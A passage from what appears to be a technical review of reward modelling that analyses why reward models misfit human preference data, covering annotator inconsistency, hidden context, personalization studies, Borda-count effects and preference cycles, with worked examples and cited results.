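Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency affects majority verdicts. They measured how much each person's harm scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of the same person's scores. People with below-median inconsistency gave scores 13 points higher on average than the others. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and report that removing the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the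 appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed with only the consistent annotators and 11 with only the inconsistent ones, but do not explain how these numbers lead to 18.6%.

Low variation within a theme is also a questionable measure of consistency. An annotator who gives 20 to a mild prompt about animal cruelty and 95 to a graphic one may be judging carefully, but would look less consistent than one who gives every prompt in the theme 95. This could help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher scores. Removing the others may therefore remove some of the most discriminating annotators along with the careless ones.

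### A retest after three days

A small retest avoids the problem of similar but different questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about the person and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
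|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People thus failed to repeat almost a third of their choices, including about a quarter of their strong ones. Not all of these were reversals, because moving to the scale's "about the same" option also counted as a change.

With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 11 percentage points, and probably more, because only ten people made the judgments. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

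The paper notes that its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% is close to the retest rate of 73.9% for strong preferences. This again treats an agreement rate as a ceiling on accuracy. The formula for two annotators also works for one person asked twice, if the two answers are independent. Ignoring ties, a retest rate of 73.9% allows a ceiling of up to 84.6%.

Researchers could separate inconsistency from lasting differences between annotators by measuring how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other on the same comparisons. Inconsistency lowers both rates, but lasting differences lower only the agreement between annotators. The retest and the agreement studies used different tasks, so their rates can't be compared in this way.

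### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

People may contradict themselves for different reasons, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should handle these cases differently. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to distinguish between genuine preferences, constructed preferences and non-attitudes, where a person has no preference.

The idea of an absent preference goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. Later researchers suggested that they did so to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that answers changed dramatically when a survey offered "I don't know".

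A constructed preference is one a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others showed that people may choose A over B but rate B higher when asked to give each a number. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when told a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. The considerations are real, but how much weight a person gives each one depends on how and when they are asked.

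A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings of the question. It also predicts what the person does and fits with their other attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted their 44 repeated cases into these categories, plus a fourth for apparent mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a response that just repeated the prompt. They classed 25 cases as absent preferences, 14 as constructed, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classed as an absent preference. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this preference as constructed because the answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

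These counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. The researchers classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as absent preferences because they decided that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about greetings. They acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable constructed one can produce the same scores. Limited attention could also explain some of the cases, although the researchers report that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks.

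A reward model can't distinguish these categories either, because it receives only the choices. If people have no preference, their choices should split evenly, and the loss is lowest when the model gives both responses the same reward. If they construct a preference that favours one response in 75% of contexts, the model gets a quarter of the choices wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable, since a 75% tendency is a weak preference, but they object to treating choices with no preference behind them as evidence of people's values.

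Forcing annotators to choose probably adds to the problem. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. Without the option of a tie, many of those ties would have become arbitrary labels that a reward model would have had to treat like any other choice.

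Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding absent preferences from training or giving them less weight, but leave open whether this would improve reward models. Earlier evidence from summaries is not encouraging. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not help either.

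Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement did worst, but the best model was trained on a mixture of high and low agreement rather than on the comparisons with the highest. Removing uncertain choices made the reward models worse. If those choices were mostly random, removing them should have helped or made no difference, so this result suggests that many of them reflect a weak preference rather than none.

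## Disagreement between people and context the data leave out

Labels can look random even when everyone who supplied them was careful and sure of their choices. If two groups apply stable but opposite standards, and the data don't record who belongs to which group, their combined choices look like those of a single group of undecided people.

### Two groups with opposite standards

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, one brief and one detailed. Sixty always prefer brief answers and forty always prefer detailed ones. The reward model receives the answers but no information about who is comparing them, so its score gap is the same for everyone. As in the pancake example, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the split, so the model scores the brief answer log(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher. It then gets all 60 comparisons from the first group right and all 40 from the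 second wrong.

Now suppose that each of the 100 people has a 60% chance of choosing the brief answer. On average, the labels split in the same proportion and the model learns the same scores, but the labels it gets wrong are spread across the whole group.

| | Two stable groups | 100 wavering people |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit overall | 40% | 40% |
| Misfit among the first 60 people | 0% | 40% |
| Misfit among the other 40 | 100% | 40% |
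| Errors on new choices if the model knows the group | 0% | 40% |

The last row suggests a test. If lasting differences between people cause the misses, a model given the annotator's identity should predict that person's new choices better.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was asked to apply. The definition also covers momentary errors of judgement, which no developer could record, so the test can only detect hidden context that somebody could have written down.

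Anonymous pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, if half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, though their preferences are different.

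### Ranking by Borda count

When a prompt has more than two possible responses, it is less obvious what a single score will make of conflicting groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for every rival it beats. With n options, the definition is:

Borda count of A = (1/n) × sum over all options X of P(A preferred to X)

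P is the share of annotators across all groups who prefer A to X, and A's comparison with itself counts as 1/2. The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

The reason is that, at the lowest loss, no small change to any score can help. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to A's score to zero gives:

sum over rivals X of σ(score of A − score of X) = sum over rivals X of P(A preferred to X)

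The left side is the total number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the total A actually gets. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so its predicted total is higher. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, ordering the options by score is the same as ordering them by actual wins. Only the totals have to match, so the prediction for a particular pair can be wrong.

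A case from the paper's appendix shows what can happen. It amounts to three groups of annotators with these rankings:

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it wins both of its majority votes. B beats C by 90 to 10. The reward model ranks B first because B has the highest Borda count, at 0.60 compared with 0.57 for A and 0.33 for C. Solving for the model's scores gives about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C.

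This order also produces more misses than necessary. The model misses 60% of the comparisons between A and B, 40% of those between A and C, and 10% of those between B and C, for a misfit of 36.7%. Scores that put A first, then B, then C would miss only 30%. Hidden groups can therefore raise misfit above the minimum that split labels make unavoidable, even when the majority's choices contain no cycle.

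With only two options, the Borda winner and the majority winner are the same. Many datasets have just one pair of responses per prompt, so this extra misfit could arise in them only through features that responses to different prompts share, such as length or tone. The theorem doesn't show how often that happens.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give responses with this information lower scores, although it matters a lot to the students who need it. No training method can correct this from comparisons alone. If half the users gain 3 points from a response and half lose 1, the response does good on average. If half gain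 1 and half lose 3, it does harm on average. The users' choices split evenly in both cases, so the comparisons can't distinguish them.

### Two criteria in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the combined HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models could infer the criterion from the prompt, even though it is an obvious candidate for hidden context. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were innocent requests.

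The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels then ordered 72.6% of new helpfulness comparisons correctly, and one trained on the mixture ordered 68.2% correctly. Some of this 4.4-percentage-point difference may have other causes, because the helpfulness model trained for two epochs and the mixed model for one, and GPT-3.5 matched the original labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion.

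Relabelling was needed because the prompt in the original HH-RLHF usually reveals whether responses were judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. Confusion between the two criteria therefore probably explains little of the 25% misfit that Wang and colleagues measured.

### What annotators disagree about

In most data, nobody knows in advance which hidden context matters. To find out, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets for *Diverging Preferences*. Previously, only the combined labels had been public. MultiPref has 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 comparisons, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5.

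Agreement between annotators was low. Cohen's kappa, weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A comparison counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

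The researchers then read samples of diverging comparisons and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
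| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| Factual mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. The researchers also agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They report no repeated judgements, so some of the disagreements could come from choices that annotators wouldn't make again.

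Reward models generally give contested responses clearly different scores, though we might expect nearly equal ones. The team trained several reward models on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model and tested them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset. One model learned to predict the combined 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie.

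The score gaps of Bradley–Terry models were no more informative. When the researchers treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement, they did slightly worse than chance at identifying contested comparisons, even with models trained on every annotator's label. A reward model's probabilities can be right on average, as Bai and colleagues found, without showing which comparisons divide people. A large negative gap on a training comparison therefore doesn't prove that the annotator made a mistake.

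Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did better at this task. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the team's versions reached 0.58 to 0.65, against 0.44 to 0.49 for the Bradley–Terry models. The text of a comparison therefore contains some clues that people will disagree about it. But predicting a range barely changed accuracy on MultiPref (66.4% versus 66.3% for the best Bradley–Terry model), because predicting disagreement doesn't reveal which side a particular annotator took.

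### When both responses are acceptable

Some disagreements may exist only because annotators had to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement and asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

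Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, so the 79% can't show that participants shared distinct points of view. Their written reasons are better evidence. For example, on a question about workplace solidarity with Gaza, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

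Participants in the study accepted several responses in 70% of their judgements. If an annotator has to choose between two acceptable responses, the label doesn't mean that the rejected one was bad, and a reward model that ranks them the other way may have made only a small error.

### Telling the model who the annotator was

Several teams have run the test suggested by the 60/40 example. The results depend heavily on whether the annotators are real.

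*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of fitting a model to individual users. On simulated users with opposite tastes, the choice of method changed accuracy by up to 36%. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's choices failed to capture this user's preferences, but a model trained on that user alone succeeded.

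Nearly all the methods, including the one that ignored annotator identity, performed about equally well on real choices between Reddit summaries from the five annotators who had labelled the most. These five disagreed on 49% of comparisons, but each sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for a personal model to learn. Wang and colleagues' ten models missed about 15% of training comparisons of this kind, and annotator identity is unlikely to account for many of those misses.

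Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, gave the reward model a richer description of the annotator. A language model wrote a short profile of each user from their earlier choices, and the reward model received this profile with each new comparison. Some versions also included examples of those choices. They tested the method on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They selected comparisons on which language models disagreed and prompts that seemed open to personal taste, which should have favoured the method.

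For reward models already trained on the same kind of data, profiles and examples changed accuracy by −2.5 to +1.4 percentage points, all within the margin of error. They helped more when a general language model acted as the judge. On Chatbot Arena, they raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 56.7% to 62.0%, but a reward model of the same size with no personal information reached 71.5%. Some of the judge's improvement may therefore have come from learning what Chatbot Arena users like in general, which the reward model had already learned from thousands of comparisons.

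Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated shared from personal preferences directly. In simplified form, their model gives user u's score for a response as:

score for user u = (w + d_u) · h

Here h is the response's hidden state in an existing reward model, w is a set of weights that all users share, and d_u is an adjustment for user u. Setting every d_u to zero shows how much these adjustments contribute.

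One test used 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal part of the model changed accuracy on new comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal part did not help even for users with at least 250 comparisons. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another user chosen at random.

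A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so the researchers also tried it on artificial users with known tastes. For these users, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that PRISM has enough comparisons per person to reveal a preference of that strength. The method could still have missed weaker preferences. It could also have missed any preference that depends on information absent from the hidden states, because the researchers didn't retrain the underlying model.

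The same paper shows why training accuracy is a poor guide to how much of the misfit personal differences explain. LoRe, an earlier method for personal reward models, reached 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons in Community Alignment, mostly by memorising individual choices. On new comparisons from the same users, its accuracy was 61%, below the 64% of the reward model it started from. The version with separate shared and personal weights, trained with a penalty on large weights, reached 72.5% on its training comparisons and 67% on new ones.

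*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found a somewhat larger personal effect when a language model predicted a person's judgements from examples. With eight of the person's own earlier judgements as examples, the model was right 50.1% of the time on harmlessness and 52.5% on helpfulness. When the examples came from other people, the figures were 46.0% and 48.3%.

Part of this advantage of about 4 points may reflect how people use the answer options rather than what they value. For example, someone who often calls a tie is easier to predict once that habit is known. On harmlessness, always guessing a person's most common answer was right 50.2% of the time, slightly more often than the language model was on the same items across all its settings (49.0%).

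Where researchers compared a real person's own data with other people's, or gave profiles to reward models already trained on similar users, accuracy improved by about 4 points at best and often by no measurable amount. General language models gained more on Chatbot Arena, but those gains mix personal tastes with what users like in general. Reward models get roughly 30% of new comparisons wrong on datasets such as HH-RLHF. Lasting differences between annotators seem to explain only a small part of that error, unless they take a form that these methods can't detect.

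Recording more facts about annotators may not help much, because it is hard to guess which ones matter. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreements between mental health experts to their clinical philosophies, not to demographics. Ryan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter judge predicted PRISM users' choices better from their earlier choices (57.8%) than from their demographic details (53.9%).

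### Different readings of the instructions

Some researchers think that personal models are the wrong response to much of this disagreement. Two annotators who want the same things from a chatbot may still disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean doing exactly what the user asked and the other takes it to mean serving the user's real interests. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from unclear guidelines as noise that developers can remove by improving the task, and disagreement from beliefs and experience as signal they should keep.

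*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of disagreement in safety labelling. Many datasets have only one label for a user's prompt and a model's response together, and some annotators may judge the whole exchange when the instructions ask about the response alone. Developers then need to train and check annotators better. A rule against "offensive language" does not specify whether a response may quote such language to teach, and developers can fix this by rewriting the rule. If annotators understand the rule and still disagree about what is harmful, developers have to decide whose view to follow.

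Anthropic's HH-RLHF data shows signs of unclear categories. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) relabelled part of it as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable, with 400 items labelled twice. Each category's share was about the same in both sets of labels, but agreement on individual items was only moderate (kappa of 0.50). In one case, one annotator called a response harmful and another called it unhelpful. Both disapproved of it, so a clearer boundary between the two categories might have resolved the disagreement.

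Better instructions can't settle every case so neatly. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a rule often means making a value judgement. A developer who tells annotators to prefer short answers will get more consistent labels and a lower misfit, but the data will no longer show that some users still prefer long ones.

Giving the model the annotator's identity can't show whether annotators disagree because they have different values or because they interpret the instructions differently. An annotator who always reads "helpful" in an unusual way is as predictable as one with unusual values, so a personal model would learn either pattern. The small gains from personal models therefore count against stable differences in both values and interpretation, but interpretations that change from one prompt to the next could still cause disagreement. To measure that effect, researchers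 would have to give comparable groups of annotators the same comparisons with different instructions and see whether clearer wording makes them agree more often.

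## Preference cycles and the effect of the options shown

A reward model's scores always put responses in an order, but people's choices may not fit any order. If annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, the model must score the chosen response no higher than the rejected one in at least one of the three comparisons. A larger network or longer training wouldn't help, because no ranking matches all three choices.

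### When a model can fit every comparison

Suppose we draw a diagram for each prompt, with an arrow from the chosen response to the rejected one in each comparison. Scores can rank the chosen response higher in every comparison if and only if no diagram contains a cycle, a path of arrows that returns to its starting point.

A reward model cannot perfectly fit a preference cycle because the score would have to fall at every step and still end where it began. If there is no cycle, at least one response never loses a comparison. (Otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beat it, and with a finite number of responses we would eventually return to one we had already visited.) We can give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, using a lower score each time. Every preferred response then scores higher than the one it beat.

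A pair with labels in both directions counts as a cycle of two. The 7-to-3 split in the pancake example is such a cycle if the ten comparisons count as the same comparison.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved a version of this condition for majorities. If no pair is tied, a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also proved that whenever majorities form a cycle, some three of the responses in it also form one.

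A flexible enough reward model can always fit data with one comparison per prompt, as long as the two responses differ. It can also fit any single annotator's ranking, because a ranking has no cycles. Whether a dataset can contain cycles therefore depends on how its developers collected it.

| Dataset | Labels for each prompt | Possible cycles |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | One choice between two responses | Only if the same prompt occurs more than once |
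| InstructGPT | A contractor's ranking of four to nine responses | None within one ranking |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores for four responses | None if the comparisons come from one overall score |
| HelpSteer2 | Scores from three to five people for each response | None if the comparisons come from average scores |
| MultiPref | Four people's choices between two responses | Cycles of two if developers train on every label |

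Longer cycles are possible in MT-Bench, a test set with human votes on six responses to each of 80 questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used this test set.

Cycles are unlikely to explain much of the 25% misfit on HH-RLHF. Even when comparisons form cycles, either a given ranking or its reverse gets at least half of them right. Cycles can therefore force a model to miss at most half of the comparisons that belong to them, so at least half of the dataset would have to belong to cycles to account for a 25% misfit. That would require many repeated prompts.

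This argument assumes that the model can give every response any score. If the model's scores depend on only a few features, preferences may form a cycle across prompts even when no single prompt contains one. For example, annotators might choose brief answers over detailed ones on one prompt, detailed over polite on another, and polite over brief on a third. If the model can't tell the prompts apart, it will get at least one of these preferences wrong.

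### What a cycle costs

Most real cycles would also involve split labels. Suppose ten people compare each pair of three responses and choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 7 to 3. The table shows how many of the 30 labels different predictors get right.

| Predictor | A and B | B and C | C and A | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each pair separately | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 of 30 |
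| Scores A highest, then B, then C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 of 30 |
| Scores C highest, then B, then A | 3 | 3 | 7 | 13 of 30 |

The accuracy ceiling is 70%, but the best possible ranking reaches only 57%. It gets 13 comparisons wrong, nine because of split labels and four because of the cycle.

Bradley–Terry training would not reliably produce even this ranking. Each response wins ten of its twenty comparisons, so the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal and every predicted probability is 50%. The mean loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a predictor that treats each pair separately. In practice, small random effects in training would leave the scores slightly different. Three of the six possible rankings get 17 labels right and the other three get 13, so the model could get either number right.

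### Cycles from several criteria

One careful person can produce a cycle by weighing several criteria. Suppose someone ranks three responses like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

If a person compares responses on accuracy, brevity and clarity, and always chooses the one that wins on more criteria, they may choose A over B for accuracy and brevity, B over C for accuracy and clarity, and C over A for clarity and brevity. Each choice is reasonable, but giving each response a single score can't represent all three choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

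A judge may also change criteria from one pair to the next, because different pairs draw attention to different qualities. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this "situational preference" in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, where they tested for it in language models that act as judges. They had a model write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers to that question. Contradictory judgements of the same pair fell by 16.1%, and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Most of the inconsistency remained, so shifting criteria seem to explain only some of it.

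### Cycles from majorities

The same pattern appears if we replace the three criteria with three equal groups of people. One group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a classic result in voting theory called the Condorcet paradox.

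With three responses, a cycle occurs only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of them. If three people each pick a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18, or 5.6%.

The probability rises with the number of responses. For at least three annotators and n responses, Liu and colleagues proved that:

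probability of a majority cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. They concluded that reward models will very likely fail to capture human preferences.

The proof assumes that each annotator independently draws a strict ranking from a Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. The annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so no response can become overwhelmingly popular.

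Under these assumptions, however, an annotator's choice between any two responses follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the weights as strengths. In a very large population, the majority would prefer the response with the higher weight in every pair, so there would be no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because the majority in a small panel can differ by chance from the majority in the population. With few annotators and many responses, at least one such cycle is almost certain.

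The theorem is therefore not evidence that people's values conflict in cycles. It also has little bearing on datasets with two, four or nine responses per prompt, because its constants are unspecified and depend on the number of annotators and the range of weights.

### Cycles from uneven attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes how choices can become impossible to represent with a single score even when everyone has the same values. The cause is that some differences between responses are harder to notice than others. In this model, the log odds (the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses response i over response j) are:

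log odds = default + attention × (value of i − value of j)

The value of a response is how good a person would judge it to be after taking in all the relevant information. The default covers influences such as the order of the responses or a liking for familiar formats. The attention multiplier is high when a difference is easy to see and zero when people miss it entirely. The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory that people weigh the benefits of looking more closely against the effort.

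A Bradley–Terry model treats the log odds that people prefer one response to another as the gap between their scores. If people split almost evenly, the two responses get similar scores, although one may be much better in a way that few annotators notice. Xing argues that this matters most for safety, where a serious flaw may be hard to see. It is also unclear whether anyone can separate how much better a response is from how many annotators notice the difference.

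Xing gives a test for whether scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly. The log odds must add up to zero around every cycle of pairs, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If each log odds is a difference between two scores, every score in the cycle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero. Xing also proves the converse, that if the total is zero for every cycle, some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities.

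This test is stricter than the condition for a perfect fit because it depends on probabilities, not just order. Choices can fail it even when every majority preference fits the same ranking.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, a reward model can fit the choices perfectly, because attention only stretches or shrinks the scores. It can also fit them perfectly if each response has its own fixed default, such as a bonus for being short, but its scores then include the bonus and don't match the responses' true values. If attention varies between pairs, a reward model generally can't fit the choices perfectly.

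Developers can still train a Bradley–Terry model on choices that fail the test. Xing shows that when choices are close to even, the model learns scores whose differences approximately minimize the sum of squared errors from the observed log odds, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers chose to compare.

The projection can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one version, with each pair compared equally often and no defaults.

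| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log odds | Choose the better response | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.06 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |

This could happen if B and C were nearly identical except for an obvious mistake in C, while A had a different layout that made it hard to compare with either. The majority chooses the better response in each pair, but the reward model scores B above A. B's clear lead over C gives it the largest share of wins across all its comparisons, which puts it first, as in a Borda count.

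The effect on misfit is small, since the true ranking would miss 44.3% of the labels and the fitted ranking misses 45.9%. The error matters more when developers train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, because the model would learn to produce B instead of A.

Xing also reanalysed a perception experiment in which 25 people judged, over 31,854 trials, which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. People's sensitivity can therefore vary widely, but the variation may come from eyesight or effort as well as attention, and judging angles is a very different task from comparing answers.

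### How strong cycles are in people's choices

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena. The data had 57,477 votes on 64 language models. After leaving out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The main measure was the cyclic share, which is the share of the squared log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. Random noise alone produces some cyclic share, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes for each pair as in the real data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real votes. The probability of a share that high by chance was 0.008.

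The best set of scores predicted the votes less well than separate estimates for each pair did. The loss was 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise. This loss is a better guide to the importance of cycles than the cyclic share, which is not the share of comparisons that the scores get wrong. In the 7-to-3 cycle above, the loss is 0.12 bits per comparison, about 35 times the uncorrected figure. For an evenly matched pair, a loss of 0.0034 bits corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points in the predicted probability. An error of that size changes the predicted winner only when a pair is already close to even.

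The result is also somewhat sensitive to how the votes are analyzed. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and it rose further when pairs with fewer votes were included. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1% compared with 4.5% expected from noise, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics.

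More importantly, the items in this analysis are language models, not responses. The votes on each pair of models come from many prompts and many people, and combining them can create cycles among models even if there are none among the responses to any one prompt. It can also hide cycles, because opposite cycles on different prompts cancel out. Xing acknowledges that combining votes could explain the result without any effect of attention.

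Feng and colleagues studied individual responses by asking 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, which made 15 pairs. Two different students judged each pair, with the answers in opposite orders, so each question received 30 judgements. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version.

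| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the two judgements conflicted | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| Judgements that would have to change to give a consistent ranking | 2.24 of 30 | 6.52 of 30 |
| Changes needed just to resolve the conflicting pairs | 2.18 | 4.98 |
| Remaining changes | 0.06 | 1.54 |

The last two rows follow from the first two, because every conflicting pair requires at least one change. Feng and colleagues describe human judgements as lacking strict transitivity, meaning that they don't always follow a consistent ranking. Most of the violations are cases in which two students disagreed about the same pair. Other inconsistencies account for at most about 5% of judgements in the hard version and almost none in the easy one. These may not all be cycles, because the measure would also count a judge who called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C.

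AI judges show a similar level of inconsistency. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models compare responses from UltraFeedback. In 10.8% of samples for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger one, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. If each sample is one set of three responses and all these cases are true cycles, a reward model would have to disagree with at least 3.6% of the smaller model's judgements if trained on those, or 2.5% of the larger model's. This would affect datasets built by having an AI judge compare pairs, but not those where the judge scores each response separately.

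### Models that can represent cycles

If cycles were a major cause of misfit, a model that could represent them should fit preferences much better. One such model reads both responses together and predicts the winner. It can learn any pattern of choices, but comparing every pair in a large set of responses takes many predictions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost with the general preference model, which they first released in October 2024. It reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, a and b, and the log odds that people prefer response i to response j are:

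log odds = a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score.

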